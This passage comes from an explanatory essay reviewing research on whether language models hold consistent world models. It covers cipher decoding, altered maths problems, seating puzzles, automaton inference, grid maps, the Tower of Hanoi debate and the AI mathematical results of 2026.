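If the model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second wouldn't matter. But suppose it has to decode "Well, if they don't pbqr, so be it", and is slightly unsure which letter "q" stands for. It gives the cipher text a probability of 0.95 if the word is "code" and 0.05 if it is "come". Based on the other words alone, "come" might be 100 times as likely as "code". The scores are then 0.05 × 100 = 5 for "come" and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for "code", so the model chooses "come" 84% of the time. It would need to be more than 99% sure of the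 letter to favor the right word.

To test this, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of their ordinary sentences to a similar but unlikely one. Both models gave the more likely word more often than the correct, unlikely one. GPT-4, for example, changed "a bridge of their owl" to "a bridge of their own". The same tendency is useful when a user makes a typing error.

The frequency of the task also matters. Rot-13 appears about 60 times as often on the internet as rot-2, which moves letters two places, and both models were much better at rot-13. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and into reverse order 32% of the time. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in web text. For numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82% and 80%. This comparison is good evidence that frequency matters, since reversing the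 order of numbers should be no easier than reversing the order of words.

### Do reasoning models still depend on frequency?

These results are more than three years old, and the models mostly had to answer without a chain of thought. In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them, 45 percentage points, is no smaller.

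o1 improved much more on rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. The difference between common and rare tasks returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with "i". In some cases o1 was equally accurate on both versions but used many more tokens on the rare one. A chain of thought can evidently make up for a lack of practice, though it may require extra tokens, which accuracy scores don't measure.

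o1 is itself two years old, and these results can't show how large the effect is now. Ciphers remained difficult for GPT-5 in the 2026 benchmark of character tasks, but that test didn't compare likely answers with unlikely ones.

### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Another way to test whether a model has learned a general method or only a practiced one is to change a rule that usually holds in the training text. In Python, positions in a list start from 0, so position 1 in the list "a, b, c" holds "b". *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) asked models to work out what programs would do if positions started from 1, so that position 1 held "a". According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 did consistently worse on altered versions of 11 tasks like this than on the usual ones.

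Despite the drop, models that did better on the usual version of a task generally did better on the altered one too, which suggests that they weren't only reciting and that part of their skill carried over. A model may also fail because it misunderstands the new rule, so the researchers checked its understanding with separate, simpler questions. McCoy and colleagues regard the drop as a special case of their own finding, because the usual rules are also the most frequent ones.

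### New numbers in old mathematics problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), from researchers at Apple, applies a milder change to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems published in 2021. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates in which a program can replace the names and numbers without changing the solution method. The models they tested generally did worse when the numbers changed, and much worse, by up to 65%, when the problem included an irrelevant remark. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis.

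A small drop in accuracy on new versions of problems may be noise. If a model's true success rate is 90%, its score on 100 problems has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so a fall from 93% to 90% is weak evidence that the model does worse on the new versions. Testing many new versions makes their average score more precise, but there is still only one original set to compare it with. A drop in nearly every model is harder to attribute to chance, though it could happen if the new numbers made the arithmetic harder.

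Contamination could also explain the lower score. If a model's training data included the original problems and their solutions, its original score was too high, and the lower score measures its ability better. The drop would then reveal a flaw in the benchmark without showing that the model's method depends on particular numbers. Contamination now affects the altered versions too, because the templates have been public since 2024.

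Unclear wording matters most for the problems with irrelevant remarks. People expect the details in a school problem to be there for a reason, so a reader could reasonably wonder whether to include the small kiwis in the total. This kind of error is different from failing to add three numbers, but it may still come from training on problems in which almost every number matters.

*LPDS* (2026) avoids one of these difficulties by using two template collections, FinChain and EngTrace, that don't start from an existing benchmark, so there is no famous original for a model to have memorized. It also uses the same 100 templates as *GSM-Symbolic*, with longer lists of names and objects but the same number ranges, so the arithmetic in those problems may still be harder than in the originals.

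The drops reported in 2024 are a poor guide to current models, and it is uncertain how much of them remains. A model that solves almost every version of a school problem can show only a small drop, but o1's results suggest that a larger one can reappear when the problem gets harder. In 2026, small changes still misled good models in the everyday scenarios about hidden requirements.

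## Logic puzzles and hidden machines: how gaps appear when models reason

In several of the cases so far, a chain of thought let models combine two facts they had learned separately, spell out a word before counting its letters, or recall facts they couldn't produce immediately. Written reasoning may therefore fill some of the gaps in a model's world model. But it could also hide them, if a model reaches the right answer on ordinary questions by reasoning while its world model remains inconsistent.

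### Three people and three seats

Vafa and colleagues tested large language models for such hidden inconsistency in the same 2024 paper as the taxi experiment. They used puzzles about three people in three seats, with clues such as "A is sitting in seat 1" or "B is two seats away from C". The state is the set of seating arrangements that fit all the clues so far. A further statement is valid if it fits at least one of those arrangements.

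With no clues, there are six possible arrangements. Now take two puzzles with one clue each:

- B is two seats away from C.
- A is in seat 2.

B and C can be two seats apart only if they sit at the ends, which puts A in the middle. Both clues therefore leave the same two arrangements, B-A-C and C-A-B, so the same statements are valid after either clue. These include "C is in seat 1" but not "A is in seat 3". A model that accepts "C is in seat 1" after one clue but rejects it after the other fails the compression test. The distinction test compares clues that leave different arrangements, such as "A is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1". The first clue allows C to be in seat 1, but the second does not.

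The researchers sampled 100 states for the compression test and checked five further statements for each. The models could write a chain of thought before every answer. These are some of the results:

| Model | Fully specified puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
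| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

(Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 0.40 on compression, but their table gives Qwen 1.5 a score of 0.53.)

GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues left a single arrangement, but it treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time. The score is strict, because one conflicting pair of answers out of five counts as a failure. If conflicts were independent, GPT-4's answers would conflict on about 27% of statements, since 0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21. Two judgments would disagree that often if each were wrong 16% of the time, which is still a high error rate for a world with six arrangements.

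A model can solve a fully specified puzzle by finding the one arrangement that fits, but a partly specified puzzle requires it to keep several possibilities open. GPT-4 may have had a good method for fully specified puzzles and a poor one for the rest, in which case its perfect score hid a real gap. It may also have sometimes rejected a statement because the clues didn't prove it, which would mean it misunderstood the question rather than the seating. All the models in this experiment came out before the first reasoning models, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones.

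### Questioning a hidden machine

In the seating puzzles, the prompt describes the world in full. Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, gave newer models a harder task, which was to work out an unknown world by asking questions about it. The world is a finite automaton like the door with a lock, except that it reads words made of the letters a and b and accepts some of them. The model can ask an oracle (a program that knows the automaton) two kinds of question:

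- A membership query asks whether the automaton accepts a particular word.
- An equivalence query proposes a complete automaton. The oracle either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a word on which the proposal and the hidden automaton disagree.

In one run, the hidden automaton accepted every word with at least one b. Gemini 3.1 Pro first proposed an automaton that accepts nothing, and the oracle returned "bba", which the hidden one accepts. Gemini then proposed one that accepts everything, and the oracle returned "aaa". Its third proposal was correct. Llama-3.3-70B needed nine queries for the same automaton.

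Menaged and colleagues generated 80 automata, 20 at each of four sizes, and tested six models on all of them. They also ran two classical algorithms, L* and TTT, and allowed each model up to twice as many queries as the better of the two had needed. Success fell sharply as the automata grew. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% of the automata with four or five states, and Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned before only some of its queries, identified 15%. The three models that did not reason (GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) identified none with four or more states. No model identified more than 25% of the automata with eight or nine states, while both algorithms identified all of them.

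Like the compression and distinction tests, the algorithms compare how the automaton treats different beginnings when the same ending follows. In the example, the automaton rejects the empty word but accepts "b", so these two beginnings lead to different states. It accepts both "b" and "ba", and if no ending makes it accept one and reject the other, the algorithm treats them as leading to the same state. Each counterexample reveals at least one state that the algorithm had missed, so the algorithm needs at most nine proposals for a nine-state automaton.

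Gemini 3.1 Pro evidently worked differently from the algorithms. In 92.5% of its runs it made more proposals than the automaton had states, and its proposals didn't grow steadily in size as the algorithms' do. It therefore probably wasn't just following an algorithm from its training text. Its approach could be very efficient on small automata, as in the three-query run, but on the largest ones it used about 46% more queries than TTT even when it succeeded.

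To find out why models failed, Menaged and colleagues took the answers each model had collected and ran three other algorithms on them, which infer an automaton from a fixed list of examples. If at least one algorithm found the hidden automaton, they called the run a reasoning failure, because the model had enough information but didn't draw the right conclusion. If none did, they called it a planning failure, because the model had probably asked the wrong questions. All six models had both kinds of failure. Most of the weaker models' failures were planning failures, and the share was smaller for the stronger models.

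The models also wasted more queries as a run went on, by querying the same word twice or proposing an automaton that contradicted an earlier answer. After about 60 queries, even the most consistent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wasted around one query in five. The earlier answers were all still in the prompt, and no run exceeded a model's context window, so the models failed to use information available to them.

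Part of this may come from the test's design. The prompt kept the queries and answers but not the model's earlier reasoning, so the model had to reconstruct its picture of the automaton before each query, while L* and TTT keep their records between queries. The models also couldn't run code. If they could, a strong model might have written L* and solved every case. The results are better evidence about what models can infer by reasoning in text than about what a complete AI system can do.

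Shelat, Raval and colleagues, in *Beyond Memorization*, tested the easier task of building an automaton from a description of the words it should accept. Models solved 84% to 90% of problems from public sources, but their accuracy dropped sharply on newly written ones. As with altered textbook problems, part of the models' skill seems to come from practice on familiar examples.

### A map the model has but doesn't use

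Models can also learn the layout of an unknown world just by reading a description of movements through it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether they can then use that layout. The researchers placed unrelated words on a grid and gave the model a random walk from word to neighboring word. A small grid might look like this:

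| | | |
|---|---|---|
| pear | drum | lake |
| coin | wolf | tent |
| moth | ring | salt |

The model would see only the walk, such as "pear, coin, wolf, drum, lake, tent". As the walk gets longer, the model's activations for neighboring words become more alike. One measure of this is

energy = sum of squared distances between neighbors / sum of squared distances between all pairs

Suppose three words lie along a line in the order pear, drum, lake. If the model represents them by the numbers 0, 1 and 2, the energy is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4), or 0.33. If it represents them by 0, 2 and 1, the energy is (4 + 1)/6, or 0.83. A low value therefore means the activations match the layout.

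Four open models, three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2, formed such maps. They reliably named a valid next word when the walk was at the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it. They often failed when the same walk was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer. Their internal maps were about equally good in both cases.

For a second task, the researchers followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as "pear → moth" and "drum → ring", and the model had to complete "lake → ...". The answer is "salt", because the rule moves two squares down. On a four-by-four grid, the open models were right only about 40% of the time, and they did worse on most other layouts. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some of them exceeded 75% on the same grid, so many of the errors came from trouble using the map rather than trouble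 working out the rule. The map was also less accurate in the activations for the examples than in those for the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert, meaning that a probe can read it but the model doesn't use it for the task.

The reasoning models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models did better, with some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed when the words lay on a grid. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt stated the layout. They could also usually identify a walk as coming from a four-by-four or five-by-five grid, although this test didn't check whether they could place each word correctly. Removing the chain of thought consistently hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance but sometimes improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

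Earlier results on reversed facts suggested that models use information in the prompt flexibly and have trouble mainly with knowledge in their weights. The grid results narrow that claim. Models use a fact well when the prompt states it, but a structure they must infer from the prompt may be as hard to use as one they learned in training. A chain of thought should help most when the model writes the structure out, because it can then read the coordinates instead of retrieving them from its activations.

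### The Tower of Hanoi and a famous collapse

A model may also have the exact rules of a world and still fail in it. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks stands on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

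In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models from early 2025 on this puzzle and three others: a checkers puzzle, a block-stacking puzzle and a river crossing in which several actors and their agents share a small boat. They ran each puzzle 25 times per model, allowed most models up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator.

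On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder ones, reasoning models did clearly better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds failed almost every time. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They also wrote less reasoning as puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left.

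When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models only had to carry out the steps, but they still failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers concluded that reasoning models have trouble with exact computation and don't develop general problem-solving skills.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and code

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments and made three main objections.

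Lawsen first argued that the models stopped because their answers were getting too long. A move takes about 10 tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But length can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the full list of 255 moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

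*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and giving it the current position before each request. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model worked on the puzzle together, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

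Lawsen's second objection was correct. The river crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of actors and agents and a boat that holds three, so the original paper had marked models wrong on puzzles that can't be solved. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases, but pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, had little trouble with three pairs in the tests by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues. It also solved a crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle is easier than it looks because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this takes everyone across in 197 trips. The model doesn't have to search or keep track of anything complicated, so a long solution isn't difficult in itself.

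For the third objection, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The models nearly always succeeded, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves. Both points are reasonable. Together, the programs and the move lists show that the models have the rule in some form but can't apply it reliably for hundreds of steps.

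### Why small errors look like a collapse

A sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. If a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

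Cutting the error rate to a tenth would delay the collapse by only about three disks, because three more disks mean eight times as many moves.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers asked models for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle and varied the number of moves. They relabeled the disks at random, so that a memorized solution wouldn't help, and supplied a rule for choosing the disk. The player writes the move number in binary, and the position of the last 1, counting from the right, determines which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the decline fitted a build-up of small random errors.

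Shojaee and colleagues had rejected a related explanation, that the model fails because its errors build up. They removed the randomness of sampling by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. But a model can make mistakes without that randomness, so the test doesn't rule out a build-up of errors.

A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. If the first error comes around move 40 with eight disks, the error rate is roughly 1 in 40. A model with that rate would solve the five-disk puzzle only about 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it nearly every time. It also failed earlier with 12 disks than with 10. Errors therefore seem to become more frequent as the position gets more complicated. The 2026 experiment couldn't detect this because it always used ten disks.

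Newer models still have this problem when they work alone. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and also describes sharp collapses on long ones. The limit matters much less when a system can divide the work or use a computer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system that splits the task into small steps solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. In the most extreme form of splitting, which *LEAD* (2026) calls atomic decomposition, the model receives only the current position and returns one move and the resulting position. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that frontier models had 1% accuracy on another set of long symbolic problems without tools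 and 88% when they could write and run code.

These results make the Tower of Hanoi weak evidence of a missing world model. The models can state the rules, write a correct program and usually choose a good next move, but they lack a dependable way to track the position over hundreds of steps. This is still a gap by the definition used here, because they can't reliably use what they have learned. However, a person who had to list 255 moves without touching the disks would probably make mistakes too.

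### Discoveries in 2026

Models have meanwhile solved problems far harder than these puzzles. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the collapse that the Apple researchers reported with the success of an OpenAI reasoning model, which solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026. In July, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new attack on HAWK, a proposed digital-signature scheme. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the scheme's strength in bits. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴.

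In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerns the logic problem 3-SAT, where trying every combination of n true-or-false values takes 2ⁿ steps. Better methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of n, and the hypothesis was that no method could make that fraction approach zero as n grows. Anthropic's refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), gives an algorithm that does so and reports that an internal Claude model found its core without human input. OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

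Nobody had written these results down before, so the models can't have copied them. A proof fails if a single essential step is wrong, so the models must have handled the relevant mathematical objects correctly throughout a long argument. This rules out the strongest reading of *The Illusion of Thinking*, that these models' reasoning breaks down on any sufficiently complex problem.

The discoveries don't show that a model's knowledge of a domain has no gaps. To recover an automaton in the sense of Proposition 2.3, a model has to be right after every legal sequence, whereas a proof needs only one successful argument. With a reliable checker, a model can find that argument even if most of its attempts fail. If it found a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, 5,000 independent attempts would have a greater than 99% chance of producing at least one, and the checker would discard the failures.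 The problem solved in May took one attempt, so repetition can't explain every success. But even within one attempt, a reasoning model can try an idea, find a mistake and start again, while a single illegal move ruins a Tower of Hanoi solution.

Finding a general method is also different from carrying it out. A model that can devise a 3-SAT algorithm that works for every formula might still make errors when running it by hand on a large one. Lawsen's test showed this difference on a small scale. Models that couldn't list the moves for ten disks could write a program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks.

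Mathematics may suit written reasoning particularly well because a proof defines its objects explicitly and keeps them in the text. Similarly, models in the grid experiment did much better when the prompt gave the coordinates. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence that a model can reason well in domains where it has to infer the state from indirect signs, or where the relevant fact isn't stated, as in the car wash question.

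It is also unclear whether the models behind these discoveries have the gaps described here, because the puzzle and automata experiments used older models, the most recent from the first half of 2026. Testing the newest models on nine-state automata and partly specified seating puzzles, without tools, would show whether models that can find new proofs also represent a small, unfamiliar world more consistently.
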